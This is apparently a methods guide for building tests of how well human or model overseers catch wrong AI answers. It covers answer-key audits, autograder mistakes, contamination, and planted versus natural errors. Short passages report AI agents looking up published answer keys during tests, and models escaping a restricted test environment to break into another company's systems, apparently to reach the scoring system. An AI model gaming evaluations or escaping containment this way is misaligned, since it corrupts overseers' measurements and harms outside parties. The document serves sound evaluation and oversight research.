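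Vendrow and colleagues note that their count of faults is a minimum, since they never inspected a question if every model agreed with the key. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues avoided this limit in MMLU-Redux by having people recheck a sample of MMLU questions, whether or not models had failed them. Checking a random sample turns up fewer faults per hour, but it lets an experimenter estimate how many faults are missed by inspecting only disagreements. If an experimenter checks 100 randomly chosen questions on which the model and key agree and finds no faults, the fault rate among such questions is probably below 3%.

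### How much does disagreement between models and the key reveal?

Researchers have also found faults in other datasets by checking disagreements. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a check of TRUE, a collection of datasets for judging whether one text supports another. Experts relabelled examples on which language models disagreed with the original label, and found mistakes in every dataset they examined. One passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but was originally labelled as not supporting the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016."

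In a specialized field, models' disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence on its own that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and the key gave a different one. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources and found a wrong key in only 23.8% of them. If the auditors had adopted the models' preferred answers, they would have fixed about 240 keys and broken most of the other 760. Human reviewers also found two cases where GPT-5.4 was wrong and two that its evidence couldn't settle.

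A method that accounts for each model's strength did much better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models with the kind of statistics behind the ability and difficulty formula in the previous section. The method flags questions that strong models fail more often than their other results would predict. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% did.

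These results aren't directly comparable, because Land's figures include subjective questions and cover different subjects. Still, they support the earlier advice to distrust a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Land also found that some datasets had copied wrong labels from older ones. Anyone who pools public datasets should therefore look up published corrections to the originals.

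### The danger of letting models correct the key

A strong model can help find the disputes, but using it to settle them is risky. If it shares the answering model's mistakes, it will change the key to match them.

Suppose the checking model makes the same mistake as the answering model on 20 of the 97 real errors in the earlier example. If the experimenter accepts its corrections, the new key will count those 20 wrong answers as correct. An overseer who rejects them will seem to raise 20 false alarms, while a model overseer that shares the mistakes will accept them and score better than it should.

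Web search doesn't always prevent this. FutureHouse found that AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer to the ampoule question. It also noticed a misleading slide on the California pharmacy board's website, which the question's writer may have relied on. A model that found the slide would confirm the wrong key and cite an official source.

Haas and colleagues took a similar risk when they used several models with search to find conflicting sources, and their own company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on the cleaned set. Their results show no sign that cleaning favoured it, since its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points on SimpleQA to 3.3 on SimpleQA Verified. The Qwen model tested by Zhai and colleagues also gained almost exactly the average amount on the repaired questions. But these comparisons can only reveal a bias towards one company's models, not whether answers in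 the key were changed to match mistakes that all the models make.

Zhai and colleagues sensibly treated models' answers as a reason for experts to look again, never as proof. Even when all the models agreed, a person had to decide. For short factual questions, an experimenter can follow the same rule with little effort by having the model supply a source and a person read it.

### Mistakes in grading

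Even when the key is right, an autograder can misread a correct answer and mark it wrong. Wei and colleagues' autograder rejected 15 correct answers in a sample of 1,000. At that rate, if a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the autograder would reject about 14 of those answers, in addition to any rejected because the key was wrong.

Haas and colleagues looked for answers that were hard to grade. They had SimpleQA's autograder mark each answer ten times, with settings that made its output vary a lot, and then read the answers whose grades varied most. Four patterns kept recurring:

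| What confused the autograder | Example |
|---|---|
| Added detail | A model correctly named the governor of Assam from February to May 1949, but added that he served until 1950 |
| An approximate number | A model said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour by 1913, and the key has 200 |
| A claim that the information can't be found | A model could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988 |
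| Hedging | A model said that the series *Severance* never states how long a character worked in his department, and the key has seven years |

They rewrote the grading instructions to cover these cases. The autograder now ignores detail beyond what the question asks for, unless it contradicts the answer key. A response that mentions several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't score by listing guesses.

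Haas and colleagues generally accept numeric answers within about 1% for numbers from 51 to 10,000 and within about 5% for larger ones.

These rules suit a benchmark, but in a test of oversight the overseers need to know them. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The answer in the key is 2,111,578, but the experimenter counts any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 as correct. An overseer who looked up the official figure and rejected 2,200,000 would be following the question's wording, but the experimenter would record a false alarm. It would be better to ask for the number to the nearest 100,000, or to tell overseers how close an answer has to be.

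Added detail can also make the autograder and a careful overseer disagree. If an answering model gives the right year for Halvern's last gas lamp but adds the wrong year for its power station, the autograder will accept the answer and a careful overseer may reject it. The experimenter can show overseers only the short answer, or ask them to judge the short answer and the detail separately. Responses graded as not attempted should stay out of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

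An autograder should also only compare answers with the key. Phan and colleagues instructed theirs not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, which keeps it from replacing the key with its own answer. This also prevents it from catching errors in the key, so a person should read every answer it marks wrong. Reading 127 short answers won't take long.

### What to do with disputed questions

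An experimenter will usually end up with some questions on which the key, the answering model and the checkers disagree. The following procedure combines the methods above:

1. Collect all the answers that the autograder marked wrong, along with a random sample of those it marked right.
2. Give a checker each question without the key or the model's answer, and ask for an answer with a source. Then show the checker both answers in random order, without saying which is which.
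3. Correct the key if a reliable source settles the matter and the question has only one reasonable reading. A second checker should confirm the change independently.
4. Drop the question if it is ambiguous or nobody can establish the answer. If a small change to the wording would fix it, collect a new answer from the model before using it.
5. Score the question separately if it is clear but qualified people still disagree about the answer.

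Suppose an overseer catches 75 of 100 undisputed errors and rejects six of ten disputed answers. If those six are wrong and the other four are right, the detection rate is 81 out of 106, or 76%. If the six are right and the four are wrong, it is 75 out of 104, or 72%, so the disputes hardly matter. If there were 40 disputed answers and the overseer rejected 24, the range would be 65% to 80%, and it would be worth paying for more specialists.

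The experimenter should settle as many disputes about the answer key as possible before looking at the overseers' verdicts. Overseers will still find some errors in the key that everyone else missed, and these are worth correcting. But rechecking the key only where overseers seem to be wrong would inflate their scores, because they also get undeserved credit when they reject a correct answer that the key wrongly marks as an error. Any recheck at this stage has to apply equally to the verdicts that seemed right.

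Zhai and colleagues preferred leaving out a sound question to including a faulty one, since a faulty question distorts the results, while leaving out a sound one only makes the set smaller. That is usually the right choice for an oversight test too, but it can change what the test covers. Among the HLE questions that did not pass the first stage, most of those in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain, while most of those in maths and biology had sound wording. Dropping all the uncertain questions would leave a test made up mainly of subjects where answers are easy to verify. Experimenters should report how many questions they dropped in each subject and replace those questions where they can.

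## Keeping the questions uncontaminated

Even a well-checked answer key loses its value once the overseer has seen it. *Contamination* is a model's exposure to a test's questions and answers, in training or during the test. On an ordinary benchmark, only the model that answers the questions can be contaminated, but in a test of oversight the overseer can be too, which affects the results differently.

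### Knowing the fact or knowing the question

If an answering model correctly gives the date when Halvern switched off its last gas street lamp, its training data may have included the local history page or the test itself. The experimenter usually wants the model to have learned the fact from the page, which is why many questions come from pretraining documents. Training on the test spoils the question, because each question stands in for thousands of similar ones that people might ask, and a memorised test answer is no evidence of how the model would do on those.

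*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines the problem similarly. Earlier access to information counts as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without the ability the score is meant to measure. The paper describes five ways this can happen, and the table applies them to a test of factual recall.

| What the model has seen | Example | Effect on a test of recall |
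|---|---|---|
| The question and its answer, in any wording | A published dataset includes the Halvern question | Spoils the question |
| The source document | The local history page is in the training corpus | Usually intended |
| How an event turned out | The question asks for a forecast, but the training data includes the result | Rarely relevant, because the facts are already settled |
| Many questions of the same type | The model has trained on questions about street lamps in other towns | Probably small, because one town's date doesn't reveal another's |
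| The answer, during the test | A search tool finds the published dataset | Spoils the question |

Angulo and colleagues' main claim is that keeping questions private prevents only the kind of contamination in the top row. This seriously limits tests of medical reasoning based on published case reports, because a model may have memorized the report. It matters less for tests of factual recall, which are meant to measure whether a model has memorized the source. Quiz archives are an exception because the source document already contains the question and its answer.

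### Who has seen the questions?

An answering model that has memorised some of the questions makes too few errors, which the experimenter can see from its unusually high accuracy. Choosing questions that the model gets wrong also removes most of the ones it has memorised.

Contamination of the overseer is harder to notice because it looks like skill. Suppose a model overseer detects 60% of errors on questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the questions and answers for 20% of the items. Out of 100 errors, it catches all 20 on the memorised items and 48 of the other 80, so its measured detection rate is 68%. If it never rejects a memorised right answer, its measured false-alarm rate also falls from 15% to 12%.

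Contamination can reverse a comparison between overseers. If it raises one overseer's measured detection rate from 60% to 68%, an uncontaminated overseer that catches 65% of errors would seem worse. Contamination also hides part of the benefit of an oversight method. If the method raises the true detection rate from 60% to 70%, the measured rate rises only from 68% to 76%.

If both models have memorised the same items, the detection rate can stay correct, because the answering model makes no errors on those items for the overseer to catch. But its right answers still lower the false-alarm rate, so an experimenter has to consider each model's exposure separately. Human overseers can be contaminated too, for example if they helped to check the answer key.

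### Searching for copied text

The simplest test for exposure is to look for the same sequences of words in the question set and the training data, which developers can do directly. For Beam's pretraining, Reflection AI removed any document that contained at least 30% of a test item's distinct sequences of 13 tokens (words or parts of words). In later training, it looked for training examples that were at least 80% similar to a test item, based on their sequences of seven characters.

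Rewording a question easily gets it past both checks. The question "In what year did the town of Halvern switch off its last gas street lamp?" has 15 words. If each word is one token, it contains only three 13-token sequences, and changing "town" to "village" alters all three. Reflection AI concedes that its later check can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions, which get past filters of this kind, raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

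Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they search the web for the questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a check of 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. The check flagged a question if the top five search results contained both the exact answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of the questions, and the true rate may be higher because the check ignores paraphrases. The rate for philosophy was 67%, but that is only six questions out of nine.

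A question's presence on the web does not prove that a model trained on it or remembers the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found copied text for between 1% and 47% of the questions in each of six multiple-choice datasets. Models generally did much better on the copied questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but copying made little difference on MMLU.

### Asking the model to continue

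Another test gives a model the first half of a question and checks whether it can write the second half. The result can be hard to interpret because the first half makes the second much easier to guess. A model that sees "In what year did the town of Halvern switch off its last gas" could guess "street lamp" without having seen the question before.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stronger version for base models. The researchers showed a model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, and none of it was in the input.

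| Share of test questions reproduced | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, main set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |

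These results rule out ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base as an overseer for GPQA, because it can write out about 155 of the 448 questions with their answers. The low figures are less informative, because a model might recognise a question it can't reproduce word for word, and a reproduction with one changed word doesn't count. The method also requires control over when the model stops writing, which users of commercial chatbots don't normally have.

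Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model has seen a test item before. All four models appeared to reproduce 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs. A model that has seen one sentence of a pair can produce the other by changing a word or two.

The researchers corrected the models' scores by counting every leaked question as wrong. This lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. In a test of oversight, the same correction would understate the overseer's detection rate. In the earlier example, it would reduce the measured rate from 68% to 48%, when the true rate is 60%. If the experimenter knows which questions the overseer has memorised, it is better to leave them out.

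A model can also reveal its exposure by mentioning something that only the answer key contains. One coding task in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks for a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During normal work, it stated hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. For factual questions, mistakes in the key can provide similar evidence. If the key gives 1943 instead of 1934 because of a typing error, and a model also answers 1943, it has probably seen the key.

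### Comparing old questions with new ones

An experimenter can also write new questions that closely match the old ones and see whether a model does worse on them. An early example is GSM1k, a set of school maths problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. They found evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

It is hard to tell whether the new questions are as difficult as the old ones. MaxxBench, a recent test for coding agents, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The rates may have fallen because the models had seen the original tasks or trained on similar ones, or because the changes made the tasks harder.

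People can help settle whether two question sets are equally hard. LiveBrowseComp, from 2026, asks about facts from the previous 90 days in a format similar to that of BrowseComp, an older set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, human testers took about as long on both sets and solved a similar number of questions. Models with search tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on the new set.

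This is good evidence that models relied on memory for the older questions, but they may have known the facts without having memorised the test. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which compares questions about facts from before and after a model's training cutoff, has the same limitation. An experimenter needs new questions about equally old and obscure facts to detect leaked questions.

The cleanest way to get comparable public and private questions is to divide one set at random and publish half. Any difference in difficulty between the halves is then due to chance. The near-identical net scores on Artificial Analysis's public and private questions are therefore reassuring, although an average over many models could hide one that had memorised the public questions. The method needs large samples. If a model gets 40% of 200 private questions wrong and 30% of 200 public ones, the 95% confidence interval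 for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

These tests are generally much better at proving exposure than at ruling it out. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting contamination as "unknown" when nobody outside the company can check. Commercial overseers often have to be reported this way, which is a reason to prefer questions they can't have seen.

### Finding the answers during the test

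A model with web access can find a published test while taking it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, and checked for visits to copies of the datasets on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. The agents found a copy for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA attempts.

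In one case, an agent worked out its own answer to an HLE question, then found a copy of the dataset and gave the dataset's answer instead. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if this was a drop of 15 percentage points, it would change the overall HLE score by only about half a point.

The real problem is probably larger, because the team's software detected only Hugging Face addresses that contained a dataset's name. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could see only pages from before each dataset's release, which suggests that later pages elsewhere on the web were helping them, perhaps because those pages discussed or copied the questions. But search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

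Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the pages' contents as well as their addresses. They tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and used a second model to check whether each page revealed the answer. On one set, the second model detected 83% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false positives.

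The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set taken from medical entrance exams. Its accuracy on those questions was 19% when it opened the page with the answer and 79% one step later. Just finding a page that named the dataset did not reliably raise accuracy, so the number of such pages is a poor measure of how much contamination inflates the results.

A high rate of leaks can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam-based set, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without it. A weaker model would have gained much more. For example, if an overseer that normally detects 60% of errors found the published answers to a quarter of the questions, its measured detection rate would be 70%.

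Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar problem on BrowseComp. Using an improved detection method, Anthropic found 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaks and reran the questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have exaggerated the effect.

The same approach works for a model overseer. The experimenter can record every page the model opens and search those pages for the question's wording. If a page contains it, the experimenter can block that page and collect a new verdict. A person who has seen the answer can't forget it, so another overseer has to judge that question.

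Searching for evidence about the fact is legitimate and should stay possible. An overseer who finds the local history page and works out that the last lamp went out in 1934 has done what a careful user would do, unlike one who finds the answer key.

### What each protection costs

No single precaution prevents every kind of contamination:

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
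|---|---|---|---|
| Private split, a part of the set that nobody publishes | Training on the questions or finding them online | Someone shares the questions, or a model provider keeps them | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Canary string, a distinctive marker that tells developers to exclude a file | Accidental training on marked files | Someone copies the questions without the marker | Almost none |
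| Encrypted file or one that requires registration | Automatic collection and ordinary searches | Someone posts a readable copy, or an agent decrypts the file | Slight inconvenience for researchers |
| Blocked web addresses | Visits to known copies | The model finds an unlisted copy or remembers the questions | The list needs updating and may block useful evidence |
| Questions about events after the training cutoff | Answering from memory | The model finds the published answers, or a later model trains on them | Unsuitable for tests of recall |
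| Regular replacement | Lasting damage from a leak | The new questions leak too | Writing and checking new questions each time |

Canary strings are worth adding because they take so little effort, but they work only if everyone who copies the file keeps them. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which somebody had removed the string. Both datasets require registration on Hugging Face, but other users had posted copies there that did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, including search filters, automatic checks of retrieved pages and human review of what the agent did.

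When a test allows web search, blocking all of Hugging Face is an easy first step, since hardly anyone needs it to check a historical date. Limiting search to pages from before the question set's release removes many more copies of the questions and keeps the original sources, but pages without a reliable date can still appear. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every system the same closed collection of pages. This gives the experimenter the most control, but somebody has to build the collection, and searching it is easier than searching the web.

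Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the test's scoring system. Angulo and colleagues note that the safeguards had been deliberately relaxed, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often such escapes happen. An overseer checking short facts needs only a search tool, and denying it other network or file access avoids much of the risk.

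Models are unlikely to have memorized the answers to questions about recent events, but this also makes the questions unsuitable for testing recall. Every model that The Decoder reports on scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp without search. At that rate, an answering model would get no more than four of 200 questions right, too few to measure an overseer's false-alarm rate. Its errors would also be guesses about things it never had a chance to learn. These questions are better for testing how overseers check a model that searches the web.

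New questions about old facts are better for testing recall, because the models have had a chance to learn the facts but can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. The experimenter needs to write the questions after both the answering model and the overseer were finished, not just after their published training cutoffs, which may not cover all the training data. For example, Anthropic gives May 2025 as the cutoff for the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6, but gives no date for data from other sources, such as paid contractors and users who opted in.

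Regularly replacing the whole set of questions is expensive, so the experimenter can replace only part of it each time and test the overseer on old and new questions together. If the two groups are equally difficult and the overseer does much better on the old questions, those questions have probably leaked.

### Private questions sent to commercial models

A private question is no longer fully private once the experimenter sends it to a model on another company's servers. Cheng and colleagues report results for commercial models on both halves of each FACTS benchmark, so the companies that ran those models had to receive the private questions. Outsiders can't verify what those companies do with the questions afterwards.

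How much test data leaks depends on the model's role. The answering model receives only the question, while the overseer also receives a proposed answer, which may be wrong. The autograder receives the question and the answer key, so it is the most important model to keep in-house. An experimenter can run an open-weight autograder on their own computers or have a person compare the short answers with the key.

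For the other two roles, the experimenter should choose a service whose terms rule out training on customers' data and check that nobody has opted in to it. An agent with search tools may also leak a question by sending its exact wording to a search company. Publishing the agent's records afterwards can expose the whole set of questions.

When a private question is first used, the model being tested cannot have trained on it, so only later models can benefit if the question leaks. An experimenter who wants to compare several commercial overseers should therefore test them all within a short period, then treat the questions as possibly exposed when a new model comes out.

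## Turning questions into a test of the overseer

Once the questions have passed the checks for difficulty, accuracy and contamination, the experimenter can set aside any refusals among the fresh answers collected after filtering. Overseers then see the wrong answers and a random sample of right ones, one at a time in random order. No overseer should judge two different answers to the same question, since at least one must be wrong.

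Overseers should accept or reject each answer and, if they reject it, give the answer they think is right. Writing down a short fact takes a few seconds and shows which rejections were lucky. For example, an overseer who rejects 1931 as the year of Halvern's last gas lamp because they believe it was 1925, which is also wrong, has caught the error but couldn't have corrected it.

When the overseer is a model, the format of its reply matters too. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models judge short pieces of code that describe computer chips. Three of them did 11 to 16 percentage points better when they had to trace the code and explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, mostly because they rejected less correct code. When giving its verdict first, one model called a circuit correct and then explained why it was buggy. Taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't help, because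 the models kept making the same mistakes.

The wrong answers can come from three sources:

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, which the answering model made unprompted | They are the mistakes that users meet | Strong models make few of them |
| Planted errors, which a person or model put in on purpose | The experimenter can make as many as needed | They may be easier or harder to catch than real ones |
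| Questions on which two models disagree and one is right | Each supplies a natural error and a right answer | They leave out mistakes that both models make |

### Are planted errors as hard to catch as natural ones?

Mahmud compared natural and planted errors on the same 42 chip designs. The natural errors were bugs that language models had introduced while writing the code. Software made the planted ones by changing a single operator in correct code, such as turning "less than" into "greater than". The 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both conditions, 22% and 21%, so the planted bugs were easier to catch. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own bug is in code it wrote to look right.

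*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for a system that answers questions by querying a database. Automatic checks decide whether to withhold each answer from the user. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors that a judge model had to notice, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had produced itself. The researchers planted the errors in correct answers, and the system had withheld between a third and two-fifths of those before they were altered. If those are typical of its correct answers, the system barely distinguished its own errors from correct answers, and the results on planted errors alone would not have shown this.

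Overseers can also miss planted errors that seem obvious. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted a different error in each of seven copies of one project and had models grade them alongside an unchanged copy. Invented data was the only error that lowered the marks substantially, even though another copy had a headline that contradicted the project's own main finding. But a grader may notice an error and deduct little for it, so a test of oversight should ask directly whether the work contains one.

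The best-known early experiment with planted errors is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to point out mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on planted and natural bugs. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that a critic model missed each one at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs came from code that a reviewer had already marked down for a clear fault.

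Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% on natural ones. The planted bugs were harder for people to find, the opposite of Mahmud's result for models. This makes sense because the programmers had tried to hide the planted bugs, while somebody had already found every natural one. A collection of errors that people have noticed leaves out the errors that most need better oversight. An answer key avoids this problem because it can be used to identify wrong answers that nobody has spotted.

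Most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs, and the model learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them. A lab that develops an oversight method on planted errors could therefore see progress that doesn't fully carry over to real ones. CriticGPT also reported non-existent bugs more often than people did, though people working with it reported them less often than the model alone.

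In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests. Reviewers had 20 minutes to choose between two ChatGPT solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and couldn't run the code. This is close to a factual test with an answer key, since the errors occurred naturally and the automatic tests identified them, so nobody had to notice them first. An early version of the critic did not significantly help the reviewers.

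The main result should therefore come from natural errors whenever the answering model makes enough of them. If it makes too few, asking each question several times will produce some wrong answers to questions it usually gets right. These are still natural errors, though a user would see them less often.

Planted errors are useful for practice runs and for filling gaps, as long as the experimenter reports them separately. They should leave no accidental clues. Suppose a correct answer says that Halvern's last gas lamp went out in 1934, two years after the power station opened in 1932. If the experimenter changes only 1934 to 1931, an overseer can catch the error by arithmetic.

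Experimenters can also measure how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication problems by generating many artificial errors and counting how often they included the exact mistake a model had made. The artificial errors covered 95% to 99% of the natural ones for the three models tested. For factual questions, an experimenter could ask the planting model for ten wrong answers to each of 50 questions and count how often the answering model's actual mistake is on the list. Good coverage doesn't make the two kinds of error interchangeable, though, because training on the artificial errors in the multiplication study still failed to teach the models to correct themselves.

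### FindTheFlaws: errors with expert annotations

Recchia and colleagues built five datasets for FindTheFlaws, with both natural and planted errors. The answers are long explanations instead of short facts, and experts marked their errors.

| Dataset | Usable material | Source of the flaws | What the experts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 answers, 160 of them wrong | GPT-4's own mistakes | Faults in the reasoning |
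| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | 452 arguments about 113 questions | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong option | Every faulty sentence |
| Modified TheoremQA (maths and science) | 95 questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 altered a correct solution and the researchers revised it | The step with the error (marked by GPT-4 and checked by the researchers) |
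| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 191 questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, which experts usually made subtler | The first wrong step |
| Python650 (programming) | 648 programs, about half with a bug | GPT-4 inserted a bug and automatic tests confirmed it | Whether the program works, and faults in arguments about it |

The medical dataset shows how hard it can be to annotate natural errors. Two clinicians independently judged each of 319 answers without seeing the answer key, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each. On 97 questions, neither chose the answer in the key, so Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside. Some of the 97 may have had wrong keys, while others may have been too difficult or reflected differences between British and American practice.

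The next table gives detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published results. The CELS rates are for individual sentences, and the experts judged only a sample of the sentences on surgery and Lojban.

| Dataset | Experts: detection / false alarms | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 44% / 8% | 78% / 0% | 79% / 5% | 24% / 0% |
| CELS, law | 82% / 4% | 49% / 8% | 86% / 8% | 45% / 3% |
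| CELS, surgery | 90% / 9% | 85% / 6% | 83% / 11% | 48% / 6% |
| CELS, Lojban | 87% / 1% | 90% / 33% | 92% / 30% | 59% / 17% |
| Modified TheoremQA | not measured | 99% / 23% | 95% / 32% | 85% / 35% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | not measured | 96% / 45% | 92% / 42% | 68% / 46% |
| Python650 | 98% / 1% | 98% / 4% | 93% / 19% | 64% / 29% |

On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini caught nearly every flawed solution but also rejected 45% of the correct ones. On the medical questions it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the errors. This difference may come partly from using planted errors in one dataset and natural ones in the other, but the datasets also differ in subject and in the source of their correct answers. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Modulo Research, which released the datasets, notes that it designed most of the flaws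 to be hard to detect, so these rates don't show how often overseers would catch ordinary mistakes.

Overseers often rejected a flawed answer without finding the flaw. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but its explanation matched the experts' in only 62% of cases. On the medical questions, Llama 3.3 70B caught 24% of the errors but correctly explained only 5%. Some of these mismatches are debatable, since even a model given both the correct and the flawed GPQA solutions identified the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time.

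Mahmud found less of this problem, perhaps because a bug in a short piece of code is easier to locate. In about 94% of correct detections, the overseer named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 41% of the correct code, caught 74% of the bugs and correctly explained only 41%. Overseers who reject many answers will catch many errors by accident, which is another reason to ask them for the right answer.

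### Using questions on which two models disagree

Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. Of the 620 items, 367 came from the pair GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 253 came from the pair GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
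|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could change their minds (disagreement resolution) | 62.1% |
| No judge, always taking the answer of the model that was right more often | 64.6% |

Unaided judges scored between 11% and 26%, depending on the judge, the dataset and the pair of models. Judges scored 49% with debates, up from 20% without them, but 49% is no better than guessing because the debates narrowed the choice to two options. The unaided judges had to choose from all the options.

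On average, always trusting the stronger model would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution (last row of the table). An experimenter can only know which model is stronger after grading some of their answers, but a judge might guess it from the quality of the arguments. Jiang and colleagues therefore also repeated the comparison after removing items until both models in each pair were right about equally often, so that always trusting one model would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations of judge, dataset and model pair, accuracy was about 59% with disagreement resolution and 42% with debate, so the advantage over debate did not depend on one model being stronger.

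The judges contributed little in the disagreement-resolution condition. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini then accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never objected. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models can reach the right answer by themselves, not how often an overseer detects errors.

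Selecting only questions where the two models disagree also leaves out every question where both make the same mistake. Like the filters that compare a strong model with a weak one, this can inflate a model overseer's detection rate, because shared mistakes are the ones it is most likely to miss. It also removes the cases where a second model's opinion wouldn't help.

An experimenter can turn each disagreement into two ordinary test items by showing one overseer the wrong answer and another the right one. Mahmud used matched pairs in this way, so the detection and false-alarm rates cover the same designs. Showing both answers to one overseer is usually easier but less realistic, because a user normally has only one answer. The order of the answers also introduces bias. When Mahmud swapped the order, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs.

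### What a rejection means when errors are rare

A test needs many wrong answers to measure the detection rate, but a good chatbot gives mostly right ones. This changes what an overseer's rejection means. Let *p* be the share of all answers that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of rejected answers that are wrong = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

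| Wrong answers | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (half) | 350 | 50 | 88% | 25% |
| 200 (one in five) | 140 | 80 | 64% | 8% |
| 50 (one in twenty) | 35 | 95 | 27% | 2% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.3% |

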